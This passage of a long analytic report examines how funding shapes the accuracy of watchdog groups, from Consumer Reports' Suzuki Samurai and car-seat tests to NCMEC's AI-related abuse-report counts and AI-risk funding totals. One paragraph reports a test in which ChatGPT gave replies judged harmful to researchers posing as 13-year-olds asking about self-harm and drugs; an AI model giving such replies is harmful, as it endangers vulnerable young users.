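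But the list also leaves out mistakes that nobody checked. The glacier date stayed in WWF's report for nearly five years, and would probably have stayed longer if the IPCC had not repeated it. Other groups may have published similar errors in reports that no major institution quoted.

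## What does the record of consumer groups show?

Environmental groups corrected their mistakes fastest when somebody had a reason and the means to check their claims. Consumer Reports, an American nonprofit that tests products, gets most of its money from people who have a reason to check its claims. They pay for its warnings and act on them, so a wrong warning costs them money or leaves them less safe.

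### Readers who pay for the ratings

Consumer Reports had revenue of $244.4 million and about 4.6 million members in the year to May 2025, according to its *Financials*. Subscriptions and other sales provided 85% of the revenue, and contributions 13%. On its donation page, *Fighting for Safety, Health, and Fairness*, the organisation says that no advertiser has funded its work since 1936. It refuses free samples, which a manufacturer could pick or prepare, and sends secret shoppers to buy products in ordinary stores.

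The same page describes Consumer Reports as "funded entirely by members and donors", which is not quite right. Its *Financial Statements* (2023) list $21.5 million of other revenue, about 9% of that year's total, mostly from companies that pay a fee when a reader follows a link and buys something. Its *Commercial Service Partners* names the car-shopping service TrueCar and retailers such as Amazon and Walmart, and states that retailers cannot pay to influence ratings.

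Manufacturers also pay to advertise their good scores, which Consumer Reports had forbidden for decades. According to Retail Brew's *Why Consumer Reports lifted its decades-long ban on mentioning ratings in ads* (2024), Consumer Reports began licensing a "CR Recommended" mark in 2020 to brands that score high enough. Each advertisement must carry a code that links to the product's strengths and weaknesses. YGS, which sells the licences, set a pilot price of $7,500 per model for six months' use on a maker's own website and unpaid social media.

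These fees reward favourable reviews, because Consumer Reports earns a commission when a reader buys and can license the mark only for a product it has praised. Any pressure towards alarm would have to come from the readers. Shi, Dearden and Lai (2021) modelled an expert who cares only about selling a report that ranks two products. Buyers would not pay for a ranking they could guess, so the expert sometimes changes the ranking method to make the result harder to predict. In their laboratory experiment, this helped the expert and could hurt the buyer. Consumer Reports has purposes beyond selling reports, but the model suggests that anyone who sells ratings benefits from surprising ones.

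### The car that tipped over

In 1988 Consumer Reports, whose publisher was then called Consumers Union, tested the Suzuki Samurai, a small SUV. News stories had already described the Samurai as unstable, and a Consumer Reports employee had been breaking one in on a snowy gravel road when it rolled onto its side at 15 mph.

The main test required a driver to swerve around an obstacle and back into the lane. A federal appeals court later described the runs in detail in the Ninth Circuit's *Suzuki Motor Corporation v. Consumers Union of United States, Inc* (2003):

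| Date in 1988 | Course | Driver | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 April | Standard | Kevin Sheehan, test driver | 16 runs without tipping |
| 20 April | Standard | Rick Small, test driver | 21 runs without tipping |
| 20 April | Standard | David Pittle, technical director | Tipped onto two wheels on run 10 |
| 26 April | Shortened | Fred Wood, test driver | Tipped on run 15 |
| 26 April | Shortened | Rick Small | Tipped on run 2 |
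| 12 May | Shortened, newer model | Rick Small | Tipped on run 5 |
| 12 May | Shortened, newer model | Fred Wood | Tipped on run 2 |

After Pittle's run, the head of car testing redesigned the course to reproduce what had happened to him. Drivers now had 50 feet instead of 60 to clear the obstacle, which staff moved three feet to the left. Small had rated the Samurai above its three rivals on the standard course, but none of the rivals tipped on the shortened one.

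Consumer Reports did not put every vehicle through the same number of runs. Counting runs only up to each driver's first tip on the shortened course, the Samurai tipped four times in 24 runs, or once in six. According to the court, one rival, the Isuzu Trooper, made four runs. A vehicle as prone to tipping as the Samurai would get through four runs without tipping about half the time, so the Trooper's result is weak evidence by itself. But two Jeeps and a Ford sedan did not tip either, and in eight more years of SUV testing the only other vehicle to tip was a 1996 Trooper.

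That July the magazine rated the Samurai "Not Acceptable", its first such rating for a vehicle in ten years. Sales fell by nearly 70% before recovering somewhat, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Safety Agency Won't Probe Suzuki Samurai Overturnings*. The article reported that the Samurai had passed the standard course and that staff had then made the course harder. But at the press conference, Pittle called the shortened course "benign", which he later conceded was inaccurate. A 1996 anniversary issue said the Samurai "easily rolls over in turns", without mentioning how sharp the turns had been. Pittle's "benign" meets the definition of exaggeration, while the full article comes much closer to what the tests had found.

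The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) refused in September 1988 to open a defect investigation of the Samurai. It said the test results depended on the driver's skill and could not be reliably repeated. It also found that the Samurai's rollover record was within the range of similar vehicles, with six fatal rollovers per 100,000 vehicles on the road, compared with 19 for the Ford Bronco II. Consumer Reports replied that 64% of the Samurai's single-vehicle accidents in 1986 were rollovers, more than double the average for SUVs. Both figures could be right, because NHTSA's suggests how likely an owner was to die in a rollover, while Consumer Reports' suggests how readily the car rolled over in a single-vehicle accident.

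British testers disagreed in a similar way. The Consumers' Association ran its own tests and urged Suzuki to suspend sales, according to Commercial Motor's *Suzuki slammed on stability*, but the Department of Transport found the results of the American group's shortened course unpredictable. Forkenbrock and Garrott (2003) compared possible rollover tests on four newer SUVs in *Phase IV and NHTSA's Light Vehicle Dynamic Rollover Propensity Research*. On courses of this kind, the vehicles' top speeds differed by at most 5.7 mph, and differences between drivers accounted for up to 70% of that range. But none of the four lifted two wheels on a clean run, which gives some support to Consumer Reports' view that the Samurai was unusual.

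### The $30 million headquarters

Suzuki sued Consumers Union in 1996, arguing that it had rigged the Samurai test because it needed a blockbuster story to help its finances. Consumers Union had recently spent about $30 million on a new headquarters, which left it overextended, and it later used the Samurai story in fundraising appeals. A former employee testified that the magazine's editorial director, watching the Samurai pass the test, had said, "If you can't find someone to roll this car, I will." Consumers Union replied that its press conference had reduced sales of the magazine, presumably because people had already heard the news.

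The trial judge dismissed the case. A divided appeals panel revived it because a jury could reasonably find that the motive and the changed test together showed reckless disregard for the truth. The panel did not find that anyone had rigged the test, and it called the evidence of a financial motive circumstantial. Eleven judges of the same court wanted a rehearing. Judge Alex Kozinski, writing for them, argued that any sensible researcher who learned of a new danger would redesign the test to look for it, and that the magazine had told readers exactly what it did.

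Suzuki and Consumers Union settled in July 2004. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Suzuki, Consumer Reports Settle Case* (2004), Consumers Union paid nothing and retracted nothing. In a joint statement, which LACar (2004) reprinted, Consumers Union accepted that readers may have misunderstood the word "easily" and said it had never meant that the Samurai rolled over easily in routine driving. Both sides also agreed not to mention the tests in advertising or fundraising.

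No jury ever considered the financial motive. The known facts fit that motive, but they fit equally well with staff who had seen the car tip and wanted to prove they were right. The magazine's rules against advertising and free samples would not have helped in either case, because they guard against pressure from manufacturers, not the staff's own hopes for a story.

The dispute was expensive even without a verdict. Kozinski cited a press report that by 1999 Consumers Union had spent more than $10 million defending itself against Suzuki and Isuzu, which together had spent more than $25 million. A company can impose such costs even when a watchdog's warning is true, so the fear of a lawsuit discourages careful warnings as well as careless ones.

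Lawsuits also exposed evidence that no magazine could have bought, such as documents from injury cases suggesting that Suzuki had known the Samurai tended to roll over. A watchdog funded by such cases would have a reason to find defects, since lawyers who sue carmakers earn nothing from a safe car. But it would also face opposing experts with strong reason to attack its claims, unlike the writer of a fundraising letter.

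### Car seats at the wrong speed

On 4 January 2007 Consumer Reports published tests of 12 infant car seats and said only two performed well. The headline, "What if this Were Your Child?", ran below photographs of a seat coming apart in a simulated crash (KPBS, 2007). The magazine called on the government to recall two of the seats.

The magazine had wanted to simulate a car hitting the side of the child's car at 38 mph, the speed at which regulators test cars. *Consumer Reports vows to do better* (Fitzgerald, 2007) explains that a car struck at 38 mph moves away at only about half that speed, because the collision absorbs much of the momentum. The outside laboratory moved the seats at the full 38 mph, which simulated a crash at roughly twice the intended speed. NHTSA alerted the magazine on the night of 16 January and again the following morning. The magazine withdrew the report on 18 January,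 two weeks after publishing it (Consumer Reports, 2007).

This was a false alarm, but the magazine believed its figures. Two outside experts who reviewed the failure, Kennerly Digges and Brian O'Neill, blamed the method. Staff had designed a complicated test with little outside advice, partly because of a long-standing policy of limiting contact with government and industry. The policy was meant to avoid "compromising the independence of its judgment", according to the organisation's announcement, reprinted in The Auto Channel's *Consumer Reports Strengthens its Policies* (2007). It also cut the magazine off from people who could have spotted the mistake.

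The review reported no financial motive. But the headline and photographs were sensational, and surprising results like this one, which contradicted the magazine's own ratings from two years earlier, sell reports. If the surprise had been good news, the staff might have gone back to check the laboratory's settings. After the review, the organisation promised to look harder at unusual results, consult outside experts on major new tests and disclose any use of an outside laboratory. Its president said it still would not share results with companies in advance.

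Charging for subscriptions helped Consumer Reports issue its correction. It had the addresses of nearly six million subscribers, and it sent them letters and emails apologising and saying it had suspended the ratings. A video channel has no comparable way to reach everyone who watched a misleading video.

Uri Simonsohn's *Lessons from an "Oops" at Consumer Reports* analyses 5,471 online auctions of car seats to measure how buyers reacted to ratings that the magazine later retracted. According to Knowledge at Wharton, prices fell by about 3% for each place a seat had dropped in the ratings, so a typical four-place drop lowered the price by 12%. After the retraction, prices returned almost at once to their earlier level. Newspapers helped by running 118 articles about the retraction, compared with 51 about the original report. Simonsohn warned that the case was unusual, because parents care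 a great deal about safety and Consumer Reports gave them a compelling reason to ignore its first report.

Consumer Reports took seven years to produce a replacement, *New test methodology for evaluating infant child car seats* (2014). Staff studied crash tests by the American and Canadian governments, consulted outside specialists and published the full protocol with ratings of 34 seats.

### The "Dirty Dozen"

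The Environmental Working Group, an American advocacy group, bases its best-known warning on tests the government has already paid for. Each year it uses Department of Agriculture pesticide measurements to name a "Dirty Dozen" of fruits and vegetables with the most residue and a "Clean 15" with the least. In 2011 apples topped the dirty list, according to Food Safety News' *Apples Lead EWG's 'Dirty Dozen' List* (2011). The group stressed that the benefits of eating fruit and vegetables outweigh the risk from pesticides, but a trade association for growers and sellers still accused it of misleading consumers.

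The list ranks foods by residue, which does not show whether anyone eats enough of it to be harmed. Winter and Katz (2011), in *Dietary Exposure to Pesticide Residues from Commodities*, combined the residues with surveys of what Americans eat, then compared the resulting exposures with the reference dose, an official estimate of how much a person can safely take in every day for life. All the exposures were well below that dose, and about 41% were less than a hundred-thousandth of it. They concluded that the risk was negligible, that switching to organic versions would not appreciably reduce it, and that the group's ranking method "lacks scientific credibility".

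A spokesman for the group told the blog Snack Girl that the guide did not appear in a peer-reviewed journal but that its staff stood "110 percent behind the methodology". He gave readers no reason to prefer the group's method to Winter and Katz's. He could have argued, for example, that a reference dose usually covers one chemical at a time, while shoppers eat mixtures.

Carl Winter, a food scientist at the University of California, Davis, also had ties to an advocacy group. The American Council on Science and Health, which campaigned against health scares and had disputed the danger of Alar, described him as its adviser when it praised the study. But Winter and Katz worked from public data, so a doubter could repeat the calculation instead of arguing about the researchers' ties.

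The "Dirty Dozen" is a better example of sensationalism than of exaggeration. The residues are real and the group adds its caveat, but the name suggests contaminated food. A ranking always has a top twelve, so if farmers cut the residue on every crop by 90%, the same foods would make the list next year and the group would have the same warning to publicise. A list of foods that exceeded a safety limit could be empty, which would be good news for shoppers but would leave the group with little to publicise.

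### When companies pay the patients' advocates

Patient groups, which speak for people with a particular disease, often take money from the makers of the drugs their members use. The systematic review *Financial relationships between patient and consumer representatives and the health industry* combined 23 studies. In the typical survey, 62% of patient and consumer organisations reported industry funding. Among public speakers at drug regulators' proceedings, 25% in one study and 19% in another had financial ties to the industry.

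Drug company funding of patient groups is widespread. *Industry funding of patient organisations in the UK* (Gentilini and Parvanova, 2023) examines payments from 74 companies to 341 groups in a single year. But a typical grant may be small. *Patient organizations involvement in healthcare*, a research review, reports that most patient groups do not depend on industry money, though a few in Britain rely on it heavily.

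There is less evidence on what the funded groups say. *Commercial influences on patient and public involvement* cites an earlier systematic review that found only four studies of how industry money relates to the positions patient groups take on controversial issues. In those studies, the funded groups generally supported their sponsors' interests. This is probably partly because funding gives groups an incentive to agree with their sponsors, and partly because companies are more likely to fund groups that already share their priorities. Patients who badly want a new drug approved, for example, would support its approval without the company's money.

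Funding seems most likely to keep a group quiet about drug prices, since a group might sincerely want a drug and still object to its cost. *Commercial influences* cites research suggesting that funded groups may criticise prices less. But a group may also say little about prices because it cares more about access.

Consumer Reports has a milder conflict of interest. If it rates a dishwasher poorly, it loses a possible licence fee, but 91% of its revenue comes from elsewhere. A patient group that gets most of its budget from one company could not expect to survive publishing similar criticism of that company's products.

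### Warnings that outsiders could repeat

Consumer Reports' warning about the Samurai never won general agreement, but its broader warning about SUVs did. In comments to NHTSA in November 2002, Consumers Union cited government estimates that 27% of SUVs in single-vehicle crashes rolled over, compared with 10% of cars. It had petitioned for a stability standard in 1988 and for driving tests in 1996. After Congress ordered NHTSA to develop such tests in 2000, the agency chose manoeuvres in which a machine turns the steering wheel, so anyone with the equipment could run them. It said in the Federal Register that these had the "highest levels of objectivity, repeatability and discriminatory capability". Consumers Union supported the choice while still defending its own course, where the results had depended partly on the skill of a few drivers.

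Publishing the method helped outsiders check these warnings but did not make the groups change them. Suzuki could attack the shortened course in detail because the magazine had described it, and Winter and Katz could challenge the "Dirty Dozen" because its data were public. The magazine still stood by its rating, and the Environmental Working Group by its list. The car seat report, by contrast, was withdrawn within two weeks because NHTSA identified one wrong number in it that nobody could defend.

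Funding from people who lose when a warning is wrong does less to keep a group accurate than one might hope. Readers of Consumer Reports had good reason to want accurate crash tests, but they could not audit a laboratory. They probably had more influence after the magazine published faulty results, when it had to win back readers who could cancel. Shoppers who pay extra for organic apples will never learn whether the ordinary ones would have harmed them, so a group that publishes a mistaken list of produce to avoid loses few supporters. A drug company that funds a patient group has the opposite interest, since it loses money when a warning about its product is right.

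Some AI watchdogs are in much the same position as the car seat testers. METR takes no money from AI companies but works with them on its tests, roughly as Digges and O'Neill advised Consumer Reports to do. Other people can rerun a test of an AI model if the testers publish their methods and the company keeps that version available, but they cannot rerun a forecast of catastrophe.

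## What does the record of media and online-safety watchdogs show?

Groups that monitor the media and the internet often base their warnings on counts, such as the number of missing children, complaints or reports of abuse. Some that once warned about kidnappers and television now warn about AI. Outsiders can rarely repeat a count the way a laboratory can repeat a crash test, so it matters what the group counted. A watchdog makes an *error of number* when its figure is wrong. It makes an *error of framing* when the figure is right but gives the public a false idea of what is happening, and an *error of silence* when it knows something that would correct the picture but doesn't publish it.

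### Fifty thousand stolen children

In the early 1980s American campaigners warned that as many as 1.5 million children disappeared every year, and that strangers kidnapped up to 50,000 of them and killed up to 4,000. But according to the Los Angeles Times' *Hysteria Inflates Estimates of Missing Children* (1985), the FBI had 67 cases of kidnapping by strangers in 1984. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a new federally funded nonprofit, had firm records of 142.

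In *Rhetoric in Claims-Making*, the sociologist Joel Best (1987) studied how missing-children campaigners persuaded people. They illustrated the problem with horrific cases and defined it broadly, which produced a large estimate of its size. "Missing" included runaways, who made up about 95% of reports and mostly came home within three days, and children whom a parent had taken in a custody dispute. The movement's best-known voice was John Walsh, whose six-year-old son a stranger had kidnapped and murdered in 1981. A parent who heard about Walsh's son and the estimate of 1.5 million could easily imagine 1.5 million such crimes.

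The 1.5 million figure was therefore mainly misleading in how it was framed, but the 50,000 figure was wrong. Perhaps only 200 to 600 kidnappings by strangers each year involved a murder or a long absence. Other totals came from bad arithmetic. In March 1985 the FBI's computer added 27,489 reports of missing juveniles and removed 27,520, so the number of open cases fell slightly. Some groups multiplied a single month's new reports by 12, ignored the closed cases and announced more than 300,000 missing children. Politicians repeated such figures. One congressman said that Colorado had listed over 11,000 children as abducted and named a sheriff's department as his source, but an investigator there said the state didn't have that many runaways.

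These numbers brought attention to campaigners and customers to businesses. *Keeping Children Safe is Good Business* (Renfro, 2015) describes how child safety became a business under President Reagan, whose administration stressed the role of for-profit companies. Insurers sold abduction policies, and one retailer sold transmitters for tracking stolen children. Renfro cites a Chicago Tribune headline that read "In missing-child business, fear sells".

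None of this proves that anyone inflated a figure for money. John Gill, who ran Children's Rights of New York, said some organisations exaggerated "to make their cause seem more urgent". A Justice Department official thought the inflated figures could do some good by making people aware that children were at risk. A volunteer with no budget could have reasoned the same way. Child Find, the oldest and best-known of the groups, had once strongly supported the 50,000 estimate, but by September 1985 it put the true number below 600. The Denver Post had exposed the exaggeration that May, so press pressure may have prompted the change.

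### 1.5 million AI-related reports

Forty years later NCMEC itself published a count that misled journalists and politicians. American law requires online companies to report suspected child sexual abuse material to NCMEC's CyberTipline, and the reporting form has a checkbox labelled "Generative AI". In July 2025 The New York Times reported that the tipline had received 485,000 AI-related reports in six months, compared with 67,000 in all of 2024. The article's headline was that AI-generated images of abuse were flooding the internet.

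Amazon had filed 380,000 of the 485,000 reports. Six months later, Bloomberg reporters found that these came from scans of data for training Amazon's AI models, as the Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn explains in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*. Before training, Amazon had checked the data for files whose digital fingerprints matched known abuse images of real victims. It ticked the AI box although none of the files were AI-generated. At least 78% of the reports behind the headline therefore did not involve AI-generated abuse images.

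Most of Amazon's reports turned out not to concern abuse images at all. Amazon filed 1,098,047 reports of this kind in 2025. After its staff reviewed them, it concluded that 99.60% were false matches and that 4,376 were genuine, and it retracted the rest. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) gives a breakdown of the year's total, which was more than 1.5 million:

| What the reports concerned | Reports in 2025 |
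|---|---|
| Amazon's scans of training data | 1.1 million |
| Users altering abuse files with AI tools, without prompts | More than 145,000 |
| Some link to AI, but too little information to say what | More than 133,000 |
| Users uploading images and writing prompts to try to generate abuse material | More than 30,000 |
| Abuse material in training data, excluding Amazon's reports | More than 12,000 |
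| Users generating or possessing AI-generated abuse material | More than 7,000 |
| Other exploitation, such as grooming by chat | More than 3,000 |

The category closest to the newspaper's headline made up fewer than one report in 200. The underlying problem was still growing, as the count without Amazon's AI division rose from between 36,000 and 67,000 in 2024 to about 400,000 in 2025. But Fallon McNulty, who runs the tipline, told Bloomberg in January 2026 that AI-related reports from everyone else came in "really, really small volumes", which is hard to reconcile with that rise.

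When Pfefferkorn and a colleague interviewed NCMEC staff in February 2025, the staff already knew part of the explanation, which was that companies ticked the box for different reasons. Yet an NCMEC blog post later that year described an "alarming increase" without saying what the reports contained. A press release for a Senate bill then cited the newspaper story as evidence that AI-generated material was proliferating. NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that Amazon had given it almost no detail and that it had learned of the false matches only a week earlier. According to Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*, Amazon replied that it had warned NCMEC in 2024 that Amazon's reports would lack the information needed to act on them. Both organisations were wrong not to say what they knew, and a one-sentence explanation from Amazon could have ended the confusion.

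Amazon sits on NCMEC's board and gives it millions of dollars in cloud-computing credits. If this support had shielded Amazon from criticism, NCMEC would hardly have left the public to believe that Amazon's products were generating hundreds of thousands of abuse images. McNulty also criticised the company, calling its volume of reports "really an outlier" in The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training data* (2026). A large total can help an organisation argue for more government money, but no evidence has emerged that NCMEC left the figure unexplained for that reason.

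### One group and 240,000 complaints

In February 2004 Michael Powell, chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American broadcasting regulator, told senators that complaints about indecent programmes had risen from fewer than 350 a year in 2000 and 2001 to about 14,000 in 2002 and more than 240,000 in 2003. He described a "dramatic rise in public concern and outrage". But the FCC later estimated that one group, the Parents Television Council, had filed 99.8% of the 2003 complaints, according to a trade-press report in Outside the Beltway's *Activists Dominate Content Complaints*.

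The council's 24 employees monitored mainly prime-time television. TVWeek's *PTC E-Mails Generate Results* (2004) reports that when they objected to a programme, they emailed almost a million members, who could complain with a few clicks. Technology Liberation Front's *WSJ Article on FCC Indecency Complaints* (2006) reports that the FCC began counting every copy of a form email as a separate complaint in July 2003, and in early 2004 began counting a complaint again for each additional office that received it. The blog, which opposes regulation of this kind, says the council had pressed for both changes. Crawford's *Breasts, butts, backs....oh my!* (2004) reports that the council disputed the FCC's data and rejected the suggestion that a small minority was behind the complaints.

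The number of complaints could mislead people even if every complainant was real. It reflected the reach of the Parents Television Council's mailing list, but FCC chairman Michael Powell, who apparently did not know where the complaints came from, presented it as a measure of public opinion. FCC fines for indecency rose from $440,000 in 2003 to $7.7 million in 2004, and Congress later raised the maximum fine tenfold. The volume of complaints may not have been decisive, since 2004 was an election year and the FCC can act on a single complaint. After the FCC narrowed its indecency policy, it dismissed more than a million complaints, or 70% of its backlog, according to Next TV's *PTC Outraged By FCC's 'Egregious' Approach to Indecency Enforcement*.

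The council also used its petitions to raise money. It asked people to sign and return them, preferably with a donation, and promised to send them to the FCC. According to a New York Times report quoted by Time, internal documents showed that for some months staff checked tens of thousands of envelopes for money and did nothing else with them. Patrick Salazar, a former fundraiser, said the council claimed 1.3 million members when the true number was "barely 1% of that figure". Eggerton's *PTC, Former Exec Spar Over Allegations of Unethical Fundraising* reported that the council called his allegations false and said he had demanded cash for his silence. Salazar said he had only wanted ordinary severance pay.

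If the documents are accurate, the council sometimes valued the petition more as a reason to write to donors than as a message to the regulator. They do not show that the need for donations changed what the council said about television. Despite its campaigning, the council's income fell from $4.7 million in 2007 to $1.6 million in 2023. It filed for bankruptcy in October 2025, and its former president told Meg James, "It came down to money," in *Conservative TV watchdog Parents Television Council declares bankruptcy*.

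A month earlier, the Parents Television and Media Council had called on technology companies to protect children from AI chatbots in *PTC Urges Congressional Action on Artificial Intelligence Harms to Children* (2025). The group had found a newer danger as families moved from broadcast television to streaming and apps, which is what Douglas and Wildavsky's theory predicts. But other people had already reported that danger, and 44 state attorneys general had warned the companies the week before.

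### Twelve people and two denominators

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, which campaigns against harmful content online, published *The Disinformation Dozen* in March 2021. It sampled anti-vaccine posts on Facebook and Twitter and traced 65% of the posts and shares to twelve people. That August, Monika Bickert, vice president of content policy at Facebook (now Meta), called the result a "faulty narrative". She objected that the Facebook analysis rested on 483 pieces of content from only 30 groups, and said the twelve people accounted for about 0.05% of all views of vaccine-related content on the platform.

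The two percentages have different denominators, so both could be correct. The Center divided by the anti-vaccine material in its sample, while Facebook divided by all views of vaccine content, including news and official health advice. Neither figure gives the twelve people's share of all the anti-vaccine content that Facebook users saw, which only Facebook had the data to calculate. The Center's sample supports a claim about the groups it studied, so applying the figure to the whole platform was a framing error. Facebook's choice of denominator was just as convenient for Facebook. The Center's response in Tech Policy Press, *Fact-Checking Facebook's Latest Disinformation Campaign*, accused the company of trying to "deny, deflect, and delay blame".

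In August 2025 the Center published a test of ChatGPT in which researchers posed as 13-year-olds and asked about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. They sent 60 such prompts repeatedly and judged 53% of the 1,200 replies harmful. They chose prompts likely to produce harmful answers, so the figure does not show how often a typical teenager would receive one. But OpenAI could run the same prompts and dispute each judgement, whereas outsiders could not check Facebook's count of views.

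### Rating AI companies and campaigning with one

Common Sense Media, the children's ratings group, takes money from technology companies and has still judged some of their products harshly. It reported that seven in ten teenagers had used companion chatbots, which act as a friend or partner, and concluded that these chatbots were too dangerous for minors, according to CalMatters (2026). Robbie Torney (2025), who directs its AI programmes, warned a Senate hearing about chatbots in September of that year. The seven-in-ten figure may include teenagers who tried a chatbot only once, so it could mislead in the same way as a broad definition of "missing".

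Common Sense Media also co-sponsored a California bill to restrict children's chatbots. OpenAI's lobbyists opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*. Common Sense Media responded with a ballot initiative that contained similar provisions, and OpenAI filed a rival one in December. OpenAI's version largely restated existing law, while Common Sense Media's added new bans on what AI systems children could access, according to Local News Matters. Critics called OpenAI's filing an attempt to block stronger protections.

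On 9 January 2026 OpenAI and Common Sense Media merged their California ballot initiatives. Common Sense Media (2026) said it had written the joint text and called it the most comprehensive youth AI safety effort in the country. Companies would have to use technology to identify young users, give parents control over their children's use of AI, and stop chatbots from simulating romance with children or making them emotionally dependent. They also could not share children's data without parental consent, according to Axios' *OpenAI and kids' safety advocates team up on California ballot measure* (2026). LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates* reported that other child-safety advocates considered the protections insufficient. By April OpenAI was the only funder of the campaign committee, to which it had pledged $10 million, according to Wikipedia's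 *Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition*.

The compromise does not prove that OpenAI's money softened Common Sense Media, which had just lost its bill to a veto and faced a much richer opponent at the ballot. A group with no company money might also have settled for less in that position. The joint text seems to have gone further than OpenAI's own proposal. But the group was now campaigning with money from a company whose products it rates, and the OpenAI Foundation later helped fund its new testing institute. Researchers could look for an effect by comparing its ratings of ChatGPT with its ratings of similar chatbots whose makers do not fund it.

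### Which errors follow the money?

| Case | Kind of error | Main sources of money | Sign that money played a part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing children, 1980s | Number and framing | Donations and government money | Weak: businesses profited, but an insider blamed a wish to seem urgent |
| AI-related reports, 2025 | Framing and silence, added to Amazon's wrong number | Government and company money | None: the count embarrassed a donor |
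| Indecency complaints, 2003–04 | Framing | Small donors | Petitions doubled as fundraising letters |
| "Disinformation Dozen", 2021 | Framing | Donations | None reported |
| Common Sense Media and OpenAI, 2026 | None shown, though silence is the risk | Donations, sales and company money | OpenAI paid for the joint campaign |

Inflated figures are not confined to one funding model. The campaigners of the 1980s gave a figure about 750 times the FBI's count, and Amazon, which did not rely on donors, reported about 250 suspected abuse files for every genuine one. Both used very broad criteria. The campaigners' definition of "missing" included every runaway, and Amazon deliberately set its scanner to flag too much rather than miss anything.

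The clearest link to money is in how the one group here that relied heavily on small donors framed its claims. That link fits the invented example of the group with many small donors, but the evidence for it comes partly from a former employee with a grievance. The link between company money and silence remains a suspicion. Amazon's money does not seem to have caused the silence about its reports that Bloomberg uncovered.

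### Lawsuits and investigations

Media watchdogs face the same threat of costly lawsuits as Consumers Union did. Media Matters for America, a left-leaning group that monitors conservative media, reported in 2023 that advertisements for major brands were appearing beside pro-Nazi posts on X. Several companies paused their advertising, and X sued Media Matters, according to PYMNTS. X also sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate in 2023, and a federal judge dismissed the case in 2024.

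The attorneys general of Texas and Missouri then opened investigations of Media Matters. A federal judge blocked both, and found in the Texas case that the group could probably show retaliation for protected newsgathering, according to MediaPost's *Court Preserves Block On FTC Probe Of Media Matters*. In May 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, demanded information on the group's editorial decisions, finances and newsgathering, according to ACLU of D.C.'s *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission*. The agency also sought evidence of coordination with other advocacy groups, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker.

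In August 2025 Judge Sparkle Sooknanan blocked the demand and called the case "a straightforward First Amendment violation". An appeals panel voted two to one to keep the block in place. The dissenting judge thought the facts did not support the claim of retaliation, according to the Americans for Prosperity Foundation. In May 2026 the FTC withdrew its demand and promised not to issue a comparable one, according to Mondaq's *FTC Settles With Watchdog Journalism Non-Profit Media Matters For America*. It had already withdrawn similar demands to the Global Disinformation Index and NewsGuard, which rate the reliability of news sources. The rulings concerned the government's motives and did not settle whether the report had been fair to X.

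Media Matters won, but it had to pay its own legal costs after a year of litigation against the FTC alone. OpenAI has also sent subpoenas to nonprofits that criticise it. Consumers Union could afford its long fight with the carmakers because millions of subscribers paid for its magazine. A group as short of money as PauseAI UK could not have lasted a year against a federal agency without a large donor to pay its lawyers.

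## Do large donors push AI risk groups to overstate danger or to hold back?

Some critics say that AI groups dependent on large donors are paid to frighten the public. Others say the donors' money makes these groups too gentle with the AI companies in which the donors have held shares.

### How much money, and whose

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of tech culture who has spent years mapping the groups that warn about AI, put their funding at $2.879 billion in October 2026. She attributes about 71% of it, or roughly $2 billion, to Coefficient Giving. Such totals depend heavily on what is counted. Two of her earlier totals were $500 million and $883 million, and she later said that both had left out $665 million for the Future of Life Institute, according to a post of hers saved in *Test Information Space*, an online collection of bookmarks. Much of the institute's wealth came from Buterin's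 gift in 2021, and at its 2025 rate of spending, $665 million would last about 14 years. Adding that sum to other funders' grants mixes unspent money with money that groups have already spent.

Reported figures for the main funders measure very different things. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* is the source of the table's figures for Coefficient Giving's research grants, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors.

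| Funder | Reported amount | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | About $336 million since 2017 | Grants for AI safety research |
| Coefficient Giving | More than $1 billion in 2026 | Commitments it expected to make during the year |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $150 million since 2019 | Grants, with Jaan Tallinn among the backers |
| Longview Philanthropy | $198 million | Money directed to reducing AI risk |
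| Future of Life Institute | $665 million | Largely one gift |
| Anthropic's seven co-founders | $112 billion | A pledge at the November share price, for causes they have not named |

The $336 million figure is doubtful because the same post also gives it as Coefficient Giving's total for all causes since 2011. That total cannot be right, because the organisation has directed more than $8 billion since 2014, much of it to global health and animal welfare, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026), an Associated Press story published by AsiaOne. The figure also seems to leave out policy work. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology alone received $97 million in 2019 and 2021.

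If Weiss-Blatt's map includes commitments for 2026, they could make up as much as half of Coefficient Giving's share, and grantees will not yet have received all of that money. Intermediaries can also lead to double counting. If a donor gives $10 million to an adviser such as Longview, which passes it to a laboratory, counting both transfers gives a total of $20 million. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* estimates that Coefficient Giving supplies 30% to 40% of the field's money, while another method puts the share at 71%. At either share, most groups would struggle to replace its funding.

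Political opponents have published much larger numbers. The Bull Moose Project, a conservative group, reported that a network around Coefficient Giving had spent $5.9 billion and pledged $37.8 billion more. *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*, a blog post, calls the New York Post's account of that report deceptive and notes that the project has financial ties to a conservative institute led by President Trump's former chief of staff. The $5.9 billion is plausible only if it includes causes such as malaria prevention. The $37.8 billion matches an estimate of what Anthropic's co-founders might give away, and nobody knows how much of it will go to AI. The project's figure for candidates, political nonprofits and AI safety organisations was $611 million.

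### The charge that donors buy alarm

Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, based his "Doomer Industrial Complex" charge on Weiss-Blatt's work. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that he blamed a change in public opinion on about $1 billion from donors in effective altruism, a movement that urges people to use evidence and reason to do the most good. He cited polling in which 83% of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, against 39% in the United States. But the two countries also differ in their press, their politics and their recent economic growth, so the gap is weak evidence that American donors changed opinion.

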